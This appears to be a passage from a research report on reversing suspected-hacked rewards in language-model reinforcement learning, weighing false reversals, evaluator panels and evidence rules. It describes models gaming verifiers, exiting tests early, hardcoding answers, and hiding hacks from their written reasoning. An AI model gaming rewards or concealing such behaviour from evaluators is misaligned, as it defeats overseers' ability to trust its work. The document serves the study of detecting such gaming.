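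Clawbacks also seemed to improve companies' financial accounts. Chan and colleagues (2012) and Dehaan and colleagues (2013), both of whom Biddle and colleagues review, found fewer restatements after companies adopted clawbacks. Denis (2012) gave a less favourable explanation, that executives avoid restatements because a restatement triggers the clawback. A trainer could similarly mistake a fall in reversals for better work when the model has merely stopped attempting tasks whose rewards the later evaluator might reverse.

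These studies compare firms with and without a clawback provision, so they measure the effect of the threat of a clawback, not the effect of false clawbacks. Fried and Shilon (2012) argue that boards rarely enforced the provisions, even after a restatement. A newer rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to have clawback provisions and applies even if the executive did nothing wrong. Clawbacks under this rule still aren't false, because an honest executive whose bonus came from mistaken accounts didn't earn that bonus.

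The threat worked on executives because they knew the rule and could plan around it, but telling a model about a penalty may achieve little. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained under any penalty. On very hard science questions, a few models responded to the penalty, and GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% to 21%. Newer models may respond more to stated penalties. If so, a clawback rule in an agent's instructions could make it cautious before any evaluator had taken back a reward. Like the executives, the agent might then move its effort to work whose results arrive early and are easy to defend.

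## Are unusual but correct solutions hit hardest?

A single false-reversal rate can hide large differences between kinds of honest work. A later evaluator may plausibly take back rewards wrongly more often for new methods than for familiar ones. It judges a response partly by comparing it with the expected solution, and an honest but unexpected solution can look as strange as a hack. If so, false clawbacks do the most harm to responses that improve on the known method, which are the ones a developer has most reason to want.

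No published study appears to have measured α separately for common and rare methods. But the effect on training is easy to calculate, and several experiments are relevant to parts of the claim.

### Why a new idea can look like a hack

In the date patch example, changing a test file looked like cheating even though every correct fix required it.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a small game called Box Moving. An agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down, and its task is to move the box up. In one version, a cell at the bottom gives an unexpected 5 points, and an agent that keeps collecting them moves the box down. In another version, the 5 points are at the top, where collecting them doesn't interfere with the task. The reward is equally surprising in both versions, but pursuing it is a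 hack only in the first. One rule the researchers tried discarded every experience whose reward differed too much from the predicted one. The rule also discarded useful experience, and the agent never reached the best performance.

Many hacking detectors flag surprises. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for agents that play games or control simulated robots. One learns which actions normally follow each other, and flags an episode if its actions are more than two standard deviations harder to predict than average. If predictability roughly follows a bell curve, that threshold flags about 2% of ordinary episodes, but it could flag nearly every episode of a new, honest strategy. Another detector flags extreme scores. If the middle half of all scores lay between 40 and 60, it would flag anything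 above 120, whether the agent had exploited a bug or found a much better way to play.

On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined system found 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were right, so more than one alarm in five was false. These averages don't measure how often the detectors wrongly flag new but honest strategies. That rate could be very high even if the overall rate of false alarms were low.

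### How selection can favour the worse method

Suppose a model knows two methods for the same kind of task. The familiar one gives a correct answer 60% of the time, and the later evaluator falsely reverses 2% of the rewards for those correct answers. The new one is correct 90% of the time, but the evaluator falsely reverses 40% of its rewards for correct answers. If wrong answers earn nothing, the familiar method keeps a reward in 0.60 × 0.98 = 58.8% of attempts, and the new one in 0.90 × 0.60 = 54.0%. Training favours the familiar method, although it fails four times as often.

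The two methods break even when the evaluator reverses about 35% (1 − 0.588/0.90) of the new method's deserved rewards. The break-even rate is lower if the new method is a smaller improvement, or if each reversal carries a penalty on top of the lost reward.

| New method correct | Break-even α, no penalty | Break-even α, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 2% |
| 65% | 10% | 6% |
| 70% | 16% | 9% |
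| 90% | 35% | 18% |
| 100% | 41% | 21% |

An evaluator would have to be heavily biased to make a new method that is right 90% of the time earn less reward than a familiar one that is right 60% of the time. But most improvements are smaller. If the new method is right 65% of the time, an α of 10% is enough to cancel its advantage, and many of the checkers described earlier make that many mistakes on ordinary answers. This assumes that the familiar method has a low α. If the evaluator reversed 10% of the rewards for both methods, the better one would still earn more.

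A new method that makes up 1% of responses also has few chances to earn reward, because it appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. Suppose it appears once in a group where nine of the 15 familiar responses keep their rewards. Under GRPO, the new response gets an advantage of +0.77 if it keeps its reward and −1.13 if it earns nothing. With an α of 40%, its average advantage is −0.10, so training slowly makes the method even rarer. With the familiar method's α of 2%, the average would be +0.55 and the method would become more common. A few unlucky reversals at the start can also make the method too rare to recover in time, as in the hot stove effect.

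If the evaluator reacts only to how the work looks, a policy may be able to avoid the clawback by changing the work's appearance. OLMo added words that confused the language detector and so got past the verifier that rejected English. Similarly, a model could keep the better method but write it up to resemble the familiar one. Its accuracy wouldn't suffer, but a reviewer could no longer rely on the write-up to learn how the model got its answer.

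### Do mistakes cluster on hard or unusual work?

An evaluator can penalise an unusual method only if its verdict depends on the method. A checker that compares final answers gives a textbook derivation and a strange shortcut the same verdict, provided both end in a notation it recognises. Unusual solutions are at risk from evaluators that read the work, such as human reviewers, language-model judges and hacking detectors, and from tests written around one implementation, such as the pylint test that required a particular function name.

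There is better evidence about difficulty than about novelty. One example is the verifier without a reference answer whose detection rate fell as the model writing the answers got stronger. Gupta and Joshi report that it rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. If those two quarters had equal numbers of correct answers, its average α across them would be about 25%, far from the rate in either quarter.

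If a later evaluator made the same pattern of mistakes, training would go well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. On the hardest quarter of problems, training would favour correct answers only if the evaluator also rejected more than 49% of wrong answers.

A reference answer may reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In another benchmark that Gupta and Joshi review, which gave verifiers a reference, general-purpose language models were still about 20 points less accurate on hard items, while the best systems lost only 8 points. Rule-based checkers' mistakes also cluster by problem. Xin (2026) compared a checker's mistakes on eight attempts at the same problem and found an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where zero means no clustering by problem and one means the checker always treats the eight attempts alike. Some of that clustering may just reflect the problems' difficulty.

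However, many correct solutions to hard problems use standard methods, and easy problems can have unusual solutions. A verifier without a reference presumably fails on hard problems because it can't work out the answer itself, so it might reject standard and unusual solutions equally often. To test for a bias against novelty, someone would have to compare α for common and rare correct solutions to the same problem.

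Majority voting is a more direct test of unusualness. Some methods train a model without an answer key by rewarding the most common answer in each group. If the majority is wrong, every correct answer in the group goes unrewarded because it is unusual, so α is 100% for that group. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of the harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

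Another study in their survey measured how majority voting affected three models. Together, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their accuracy at a single attempt stayed flat or rose. A developer who tracked only single-attempt accuracy would have missed the loss. This is a more extreme case than a clawback, though, because majority voting also rewards wrong answers when they are in the majority.

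### What happens to the variety of solutions

If false reversals fell mainly on rare methods, they should leave a model with fewer ways to solve a problem. The only direct experiment on false rejections and repeated attempts found small losses, but it spread the errors evenly by adding them to the verifier at random. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They tested each model on six sets of problems, with 32 attempts per problem, and averaged the results over three training runs.

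| Mistake added to the verifier | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 70.1% |
| Rejects 5% of correct answers | 48.2% | 69.8% |
| Rejects 10% of correct answers | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| Accepts 5% of wrong answers | 47.6% | 68.9% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 46.8% | 67.7% |

Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, hardly more than the standard deviation between training runs of about 0.5 points. It lowered the share of problems solved at least once by 0.8 points. Accepting wrong answers at the same rate lowered both measures by roughly three times as much.

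This is good evidence that a small, uniform α does little harm, but weaker evidence about its effect on variety. A model that solves a problem in 32 attempts may have used one method or ten, and Fu and colleagues point out that this score doesn't directly measure how many strategies a model uses. The errors were also spread evenly, so they hit rare and common methods equally often, and the results don't cover the case where rare methods are hit more often.

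In a separate test without added errors, Fu and colleagues did count strategies. They took 441 problems that two versions of a larger model each solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, and drew eight correct solutions per problem from each version. A program grouped the solutions by their reasoning, ignoring the final answers. They had set up the program using pairs of solutions that two mathematicians had judged to use the same or different strategies. The version trained with ordinary GRPO used an average of 2.31 strategies per problem. Repeating this count after training with false rejections, some random and some aimed at rare strategies, would nearly settle the question.

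The second version used 2.68 strategies per problem, because its training included a bonus for variety among correct solutions. The bonus is the effective entropy,

H = −Σ r π log π,

where π is the probability of a response, r is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all possible responses. Maximising H makes accepted responses more probable, and it pushes hardest on the ones the model rarely gives.

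Without such a bonus, a trainer has little protection against narrowing. Fu and colleagues show that if reward is the only objective, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it uses one method or many. A small difference in α between two equally good methods could then lead training to favor one. But the bonus also depends on the verifier. With uniform false rejections and no false acceptances, H shrinks to 1 − α of its true value, a loss of only 5% or 10% in their experiment. If the evaluator instead reversed 40% of the rewards for new methods and 2% for familiar ones, the bonus would weaken far more for the new methods, which it is meant to support.

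Training can narrow the range of a model's solutions even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one family of solutions starts by multiplying the 4 by another number. A computer can list every valid solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them a model found in 320 attempts.

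One model was trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and another with GRPO. As their accuracy rose, both found a smaller share of the valid solutions.

| Model and update | Correct at first attempt | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, update 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, update 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, update 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, update 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Before training, the PPO model had found only 9.7%, mostly because it rarely wrote an answer in a valid format, so training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. Arithmetic is easy to check exactly, so false rejections are unlikely to have caused the decline. Zhou and Li attribute the decline to the same slow recovery that follows bad early results, in which a family of solutions that starts out worse than average becomes rare and then influences fewer updates.

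The models could still carry out many of the solutions they had stopped trying. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation, the PPO model's success rate on rarely used families rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Combining some of the model's later layers with the weights from update 50 also increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without lowering its accuracy.

A drop in variety after a developer introduces clawbacks is therefore weak evidence that false reversals caused it. The developer would need to compare the run with a second one that had the same training but no false reversals. False reversals could still have an effect out of proportion to their number, because a few early on could start a family of solutions declining.

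Gupta and Joshi report that after Zhu and Kang trained a model on systematically wrong reference answers, it solved fewer problems in several attempts than it had before training. This setting is harsher than a clawback, and because the training also rewarded wrong answers, the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from rejecting correct ones.

### Separating real improvement from gaming

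An evaluator that flags anything unexpected will flag new methods along with hacks. A better test would look for a feature that hacks have and real improvements don't.

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) alter high-scoring responses and measure how the scores change. For a text, they make five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. If the score drops a lot when the format changes but not when the content does, it probably came from the format. For a simulated robot, they change features that an agent might exploit, such as the physics settings.

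In one example, a judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive summary full of headings and bullet points, while human raters gave it 5.1. Format accounted for more than the whole gain in score. The judge gave a clear, concise summary 8.1, and human raters gave it 7.9. For that summary, content contributed nearly twice as much as format.

Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 pairs of responses that three people had labelled. About 17% of the pairs involved gaming. With standard settings, 74.2% of the alarms were right. The error rate depended on whether the rewritten versions kept the meaning of the original, which the researchers checked automatically by measuring similarity and testing whether each text implied the other.

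| How the test was run | Gaming caught | False alarms on legitimate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard checks on the rewrites | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Stricter checks on the rewrites | 71.3% | 3.1% |
| Format rewrites that failed the checks | Not given | 18.3% |
| The same, with human or other extra checks | Not given | 4.2% |

If a trainer used the standard test to decide on clawbacks, α would be about 6% and J about 0.72, which is better than many of the verifiers described earlier. But if only 2% of rewards were undeserved, nearly four in five clawbacks would still be false. The stricter checks would lower that share to about two in three.

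A legitimate but unusual method should do well on this test, because its score won't fall when a program changes headings or bullet points. The test could therefore prevent a reversal based on suspicion about style, but it can't help if the reviewer objects to the method itself. Unusual work may also be harder to paraphrase accurately, so more of the rewrites would fail their checks and the false-alarm rate would move towards 18%. For robots, a legitimate manoeuvre that needs exact timing may fail when the physics changes slightly, just as exploiting a bug would, so the test can wrongly flag it as cheating.

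Opryshko and colleagues' method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, evaluates an experience by what the agent would learn from it. When an action brings an unexpected reward, the method makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains one on data that includes the new experience and the other on data that doesn't. An estimator that has learned to recognize good performance then scores both copies. If the copy trained with the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the original agent may learn from it. Otherwise the method discards the experience.

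This solves the problem in Box Moving. When the 5 points are at the bottom, the copy that learns to pursue them scores worse at moving the box up, so the method rejects the experience. When they are at the top, the method accepts everything and the agent learns the best strategy. Across four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learning algorithms hacked the reward. Discarding the suspicious experiences worked better than penalising them, partly because the penalties discouraged the temporary copies from trying the suspicious behaviour, which made that behaviour harder to judge.

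Opryshko and colleagues also prove a limit on how much improvement a false rejection can prevent. If the estimator's score for each copy is within ε of that copy's true performance, the method never rejects an experience that would improve true performance by more than 2ε. The largest loss occurs when the estimator scores the better copy ε too low and the other ε too high. For example, if the scores are accurate to within 5 points, the method may reject a real improvement of up to 10 points.

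The guarantee limits the size of each mistake, but not how often mistakes happen. It is probably weakest for new solutions, where ε will be larger because an estimator tends to be least accurate about behaviour it has rarely seen. The method needs some initial experience that contains no hacking, and a poor estimator at the start can lock in the wrong preferences. In a game where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. In five of the seven tasks, keeping the initial reward estimates fixed worked as well as making the comparisons.

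The comparisons would also take a lot of compute for a language model. On the simulated robots, they made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though the method ran them only for surprising rewards. A trainer could run the comparison only for disputed responses that use a rare method. Before reversing the reward, the trainer would train two copies of the model, one with the response and one without it, and test both on fresh tasks with easily checked answers. One response may change a large model too little to measure, so the trainer would probably have to test a batch of similar responses together.

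## How much agreement among evaluators should a reversal require?

When a reward is in doubt, a trainer can ask several evaluators to judge the same work. They will sometimes disagree, and even when they agree they may all be wrong. The strength of the evidence needed to reverse a reward depends on how much harm it would do to take back a deserved reward and how much it would do to leave an undeserved one in place.

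Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the reward was undeserved. Let C_f be the cost of a false reversal and C_m the cost of missing a justified one. Taking the reward back costs (1 − q)C_f on average, and leaving it in place costs qC_m. Reversing is the cheaper choice when

q > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a false reversal is as bad as a missed one, the threshold for reversal is 50%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%.

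A false reversal does more harm if it comes with a penalty, or if it affects an honest method that the model has just started to try. A missed reversal does more harm if the model can repeat the hack at will. Screening, which only drops the response from training, harms honest work less than a penalty does, so it can require less agreement among evaluators.

Courts also have to choose how much proof to require. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which fits the formula if both mistakes are equally bad. Criminal courts demand much stronger proof. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2011), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that the best standard depends on how it affects behaviour, not on a fixed probability of guilt. A weaker standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless acts that might look harmful, and the best standard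 balances these effects.

In training, too, once clawbacks have eliminated hacking, q is close to zero for nearly every flag, but the hacking might return if the trainer stopped reversing rewards. C_m therefore has to include the future hacking that a missed reversal encourages, and C_f has to include the honest behaviour that a false reversal discourages.

### What a vote is worth

Suppose 5% of provisional rewards are undeserved, and each evaluator votes to reverse 80% of the undeserved rewards (τ = 0.8) and 10% of the deserved ones (α = 0.1). Suppose also that the evaluators' mistakes are independent, so one evaluator's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely.

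Before anyone votes, the odds that a reward is undeserved are 1 to 19. A vote to reverse is eight times as likely when the reward is undeserved (0.8/0.1), so it multiplies the odds by 8. A vote to keep is 4.5 times as likely when the reward is deserved (0.9/0.2), so it divides the odds by 4.5. If a share p of rewards is undeserved and r of k evaluators vote to reverse, the odds become

p/(1 − p) × (τ/α)^r × ((1 − τ)/(1 − α))^(k − r),

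and the trainer should reverse when they exceed C_f/C_m.

| Votes to reverse | Chance the reward was undeserved, if 5% are | The same, if 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 of 2 | 77% | 57% |
| 1 of 3 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 43% | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 91% |

Two votes out of two for reversal are much stronger evidence than two out of three, because the third evaluator's vote to keep the reward is evidence against reversal. If a false reversal is three times as bad as a missed one, a reversal is justified only when the probability that the reward was undeserved is at least 75%. Two out of two votes just reach that threshold, while a two-to-one majority falls far below it. The majority wouldn't justify a reversal even if both mistakes were equally bad.

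A majority rule reverses rewards after both two-to-one and unanimous votes. About 63% of all these reversals are justified, but most of the two-to-one reversals are false. A designer who audited the rule using only the overall figure might not notice this.

The results also depend heavily on α. Many of the checkers described earlier reject far more than 10% of correct answers. If α were 20%, each vote to reverse would multiply the odds by only 4, and three unanimous votes would give 77% instead of 96%.

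### When evaluators make the same mistakes

These figures assume that evaluators make mistakes independently, but language models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

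The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation where the models made mistakes at the same rates but independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

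Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6, and the first five already provide 1.96.

Choosing models from different companies did little to help. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the overlap, and n fell to 1.94. On another task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, n was 1.99.

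The exact figure may not apply to a panel that decides reversals, because the sentence pairs are more ambiguous than many training tasks and the nine models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. But ambiguity can't fully explain the low n, which was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

The next table shows how shared mistakes could affect a rule requiring a unanimous vote. Each evaluator still has a τ of 0.8 and an α of 0.1, and 5% of rewards are undeserved. The middle column uses a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated votes. Some cases are more misleading than others, so any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.39. In the last column, every evaluator misjudges the same 5% of honest cases, and all other votes are independent.

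| Unanimous votes to reverse | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.39 | 5% of honest cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 77% | 45% | 39% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 35% |
| 9 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 12% |

With correlated errors, nine unanimous votes give about as much confidence as two independent ones. Three unanimous votes no longer clear a 75% bar.

In the last column, adding evaluators eventually lowers the chance that a unanimous reversal is justified. With more evaluators, it is more likely that one of them misses a real hack and blocks the reversal, while the honest cases that fool everyone still get a unanimous vote. Even if evaluators never missed a hack, at most 51% of unanimous reversals would be justified, because out of every 1,000 rewards, 50 would be undeserved and 47.5 would be deserved but look undeserved to every evaluator. For 75% of unanimous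 reversals to be justified, fewer than about 1.8% of honest cases could fool the whole panel.

A designer needs to know how often all the evaluators wrongly vote to reverse the reward for the same honest work, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates alone. The designer can measure this by giving the panel work already known to be honest, including unusual solutions, and counting the unanimous votes to reverse.

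### Can better counting correct for shared mistakes?

If several evaluators dislike long answers, their votes against a long answer should count for less. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make this correction without knowing any of the right answers. They assume that evaluators' scores depend on two kinds of hidden factor: the true quality of the work, and confounders such as length or style that affect many evaluators at once.

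The method analyzes how the judges' scores vary together across many cases. It separates direct links between particular judges from patterns shared by the whole panel, then breaks the panel-wide patterns into factors. It usually treats the strongest factor as quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores correlate with it.

The researchers used 11 to 20 small models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. On six numerical scoring tasks, their method had the smallest average error every time, up to 26.8% below that of a majority vote. On six tasks with two possible verdicts, one of its two versions was the most accurate method on five. The choice of version mattered on SHP, a set of human preferences between responses, where one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

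Kohli got less encouraging results from older methods. One estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, and another gives more weight to judges that were right more often on cases with known answers. The older methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a majority vote on another.

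Kohli didn't test CARE but argues that it has the same limit, partly because models from the same company are only slightly more alike than models from different companies. That argument is incomplete, since a confounder such as length can affect every company's models. The two studies also used different judges, tasks and measures of success, so they don't directly contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested either approach inside reinforcement learning.

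For clawbacks, the greatest danger is a mistake that the whole panel shares. If every evaluator votes to reverse an honest reward, the votes look the same as those for a hack that everyone caught, so no weighting can separate the two cases. CARE might make such a mistake worse. If the evaluators' strongest shared tendency were to distrust unfamiliar methods, CARE could treat that tendency as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated cases when the strongest factor may not be quality. A trainer would need to include unusual honest work in that set.

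### What does disagreement mean?

Disagreement among evaluators may be evidence about the work. Evaluators could split over a new method because some recognise that it works and others see only that it is unfamiliar. They could also split over a wrong answer because only some of them notice the mistake.

Gupta and Joshi report that the answers on which verifiers disagreed in *CompassVerifier* were mostly incorrect, which they take as a sign that model judges accept too many answers. For that study, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three small models compared each response with a reference answer, and the researchers removed the cases on which all three agreed. A stronger model then judged the rest several times with different instructions. People labelled the cases still in dispute, and most of the useful ones went into a test set.

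The finished test set appears to contain about four correct answers for every six incorrect ones, plus a small share of invalid responses. This is weak evidence about disputes in general, because the researchers filtered and balanced the set. The set also covers answers of every kind, whereas a later evaluator reviews only those the fast verifier accepted. Even if the ratio held for those answers, a 60% chance that an answer is incorrect would meet a 50% threshold for reversal but not a 75% one.

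In the voting example, by contrast, if the three evaluators disagree in any way, there is a 91% chance that the reward was deserved, because honest work is common among the rewards they review. After one vote to reverse and two to keep, the trainer should be more confident that the reward was deserved than before the vote.

Disagreement can also point to a faulty task. When people labelled the disputed cases for Liu and colleagues, they put ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers in a separate category. In other cases the judges applied different standards. For example, a judge would normally accept an equivalent formula, but should reject it if the task was to simplify the formula.

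No published test appears to show whether evaluators disagree more often about new methods than about familiar ones. Kohli found a correlation of only 0.30 between disagreement among the models and disagreement among people, so a split panel of models doesn't reliably identify cases that people would find ambiguous.

Since a dispute can have such different causes, the trainer should usually escalate it to a better-informed evaluator. That evaluator can take back an undeserved reward, let an unusual solution keep its reward, or remove a faulty task. The trainer can't tell from a vote count which of these to do.

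Escalation can be limited to a small share of rewards. In the voting example, the trainer could reverse a reward at once when the vote to reverse is unanimous and escalate only when it is two to one. That would escalate about 45 of every 1,000 rewards, 19 of them undeserved and 26 deserved. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 95% of the undeserved ones and wrongly reverses 2% of the deserved ones. Compared with reversing only the unanimous cases, the trainer would catch about 18 more undeserved rewards per 1,000 and falsely reverse about 0.5 more deserved ones. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't share the panel's mistakes, which is more plausible if the reviewer can see the whole project or run new tests than if it reads the same short summary.

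### Trusting a judge only when it is confident

A single judge can also escalate its own doubtful cases. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measure a model's confidence in each verdict and accept only verdicts with high enough confidence. Cheap models judge first, and stronger models take the unresolved cases. The user chooses how often the accepted verdicts should match human ones, and the method provides a mathematical guarantee of that level of agreement.

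The method was tested on comparisons of chatbot responses where GPT-4 by itself almost never reached 80% agreement with people. It guaranteed over 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases, even though it used much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B. For the remaining cases, a trainer would need a default, such as keeping the reward or asking a person.

High overall agreement isn't enough for clawbacks. When 5% of rewards are undeserved, an evaluator with a τ of 0.8 and an α of 0.1 gives the right verdict on 89.5% of rewards, but 70% of its reversals are false. Most of its correct verdicts come from leaving deserved rewards alone. A useful guarantee for clawbacks would therefore have to cover reversals separately.

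A trainer can check this with a fairly small sample. If careful reviewers examine 11 randomly chosen reversals and find all of them justified, the trainer can be about 95% confident that at least 75% of all such reversals are justified. Raising that 75% to 90% would require 29 reversals, again with no mistakes. The trainer would have to repeat the check during training, because last week's sample is weak evidence about a model whose behaviour has since changed.

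### Asking for evidence instead of votes

A trainer can also require particular kinds of evidence before reversing a reward, no matter how many evaluators are suspicious. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used such a rule to count hacks by coding models. Their models could cheat a weak test in three known ways: ending the test program early with a success signal, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a configuration file that turns failures into passes.

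The researchers confirmed a hack only if all three of these conditions held:

- A detector found one of the known methods of cheating in the code.
- The code passed the weak test.
- The code failed a strict test, which ran the solution separately and compared its output directly with the expected answer.

An honest explanation is much less likely when a solution both contains suspicious code and fails the strict test. Neither finding is enough by itself to justify a reversal. The suspicious code may never run, or the solution may be correct without it, and a solution can fail the strict test for a reason unrelated to cheating.

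The benefit comes from combining checks that tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose the detector flags 90% of undeserved rewards and 5% of deserved ones, and the strict test fails 95% of undeserved rewards and 10% of deserved ones. If their mistakes are independent and 5% of rewards are undeserved, a reward that fails both checks has a 90% chance of being undeserved. Two language models reading the same code would have to be very accurate and make very different mistakes to match that.

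The rule would protect the agent that changed a test file while fixing the date format only if the strict test was correct. The patch would pass a test of the new format, so the agent would keep its reward. But if the trainer used the old test file as the strict test, the patch would fail, and a detector that looked for edited tests would flag it. The agent would then lose a reward it deserved, even though the rule seemed to require strong evidence.

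Evidence rules also miss hacks that nobody has described yet. Some models in the study learned to write the expected test answers directly into their code. This passed even the strict test, and the rule didn't count it because it wasn't one of the three known methods. A trainer who used the rule for clawbacks would have a low α but a τ of zero for that hack until someone added a check for it.

Evidence from the code doesn't depend on how the model explains itself. Hu and colleagues found that two of their four models hid or disguised nearly all their confirmed hacks in their written reasoning, so evaluators who relied on that reasoning could all miss the same hack. When the researchers had another model review the code, fewer hacks got through, but the reviewer sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

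The audit in *Occamy-1.0* applies a similar rule to long office tasks, which may have no strict test. Automatic detectors first look for signs of manipulation, such as an unusually high reward for very little work. A reviewer then reads every recorded run in the context of its task, and suspicious runs get an independent second review. For serious cases, the auditors also compare the judgement with the raw record of the agent's actions. They confirm a hack only if they can identify a specific action that caused the manipulation.

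An efficient new method can also earn a high reward for little work, so the early detectors might flag the solutions that a developer wants. Requiring a causal link protects those solutions, because the reviewer has to say what the agent did to the evaluation, and being surprised by the result isn't enough.

When evidence is missing, the audit returns "unknown" and the trainer must decide what to do with the reward. The developers of Occamy set aside runs with incomplete evidence before training, so the model learns nothing from them. But if missing evidence always protects an agent, training could reward it for deleting its logs. The trainer should therefore keep the record where the agent can't change it, and treat proven tampering with it as evidence in its own right.

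### Minimise false acceptances or maximise J?

Researchers disagree about which mistakes a designer should try hardest to avoid. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first, where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. They cite Rad and colleagues for the conflicting advice to maximise J instead of looking at precision alone.

The argument for precision is that an accepted hack can do lasting damage. A model that finds an output the verifier wrongly accepts can keep producing it, as Qwen did when it learned that the word "python" earned a reward. A false rejection withholds a reward but doesn't teach the model a trick. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, wrongly accepting answers also did more harm than wrongly rejecting them at the same J.

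The direct evidence for putting precision first is weaker than the survey suggests. Plesner and colleagues compared different mixtures of the two mistakes, but they say in the current version of their paper that this experiment can't isolate a general trade-off between them. Their comparison of a small judge with a larger one doesn't settle the question either.

The argument for J is that a verifier can have high precision and still be of little use. One that accepts 1% of correct answers and no wrong ones has perfect precision, but its J is only 0.01 and the model would learn very slowly. Precision also changes as the model improves, even if the verifier stays the same, while J does not. If the verifier's errors are random, the sign of J determines the direction of learning.

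Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that an imprecise verifier can still help if the trainer doesn't treat its verdicts as final. Liao and colleagues (2026) used a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% to give some answers more weight in a majority vote. Weighting the vote this way worked better than an ordinary majority vote for all 15 combinations of model and test, but using the same verifier to discard answers made the results worse.

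For clawbacks, the two pieces of advice lead to different voting rules. The table compares these rules for the three independent evaluators, again with 5% of rewards undeserved. In the last column, each missed reversal counts as 1 and each false reversal counts as 3.

| Votes needed to reverse | α | τ | J | Undeserved share of the rewards kept | Cost per 1,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverse | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% | 50 |
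| At least 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 99.2% | 0.72 | 0.06% | 773 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 89.6% | 0.87 | 0.6% | 85 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 51.2% | 0.51 | 2.5% | 27 |

Reversing after a single vote leaves the fewest undeserved rewards in place, while requiring a majority gives the largest J. With the errors weighted as they are here, requiring all three votes gives the lowest loss, even though it has the lowest J of the three voting rules. A simple majority gives a higher loss than never reversing anything.

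The results differ because each aim implies a different view of how harmful a missed reversal is compared with a false one. Maximising J means reversing whenever the votes raise q above its starting value. When 5% of rewards are undeserved, that means reversing whenever q is above 5%, which minimises total harm only if a missed reversal does 19 times as much harm as a false one. Reversing after one vote in three makes sense only if a missed reversal does about 48 times as much.

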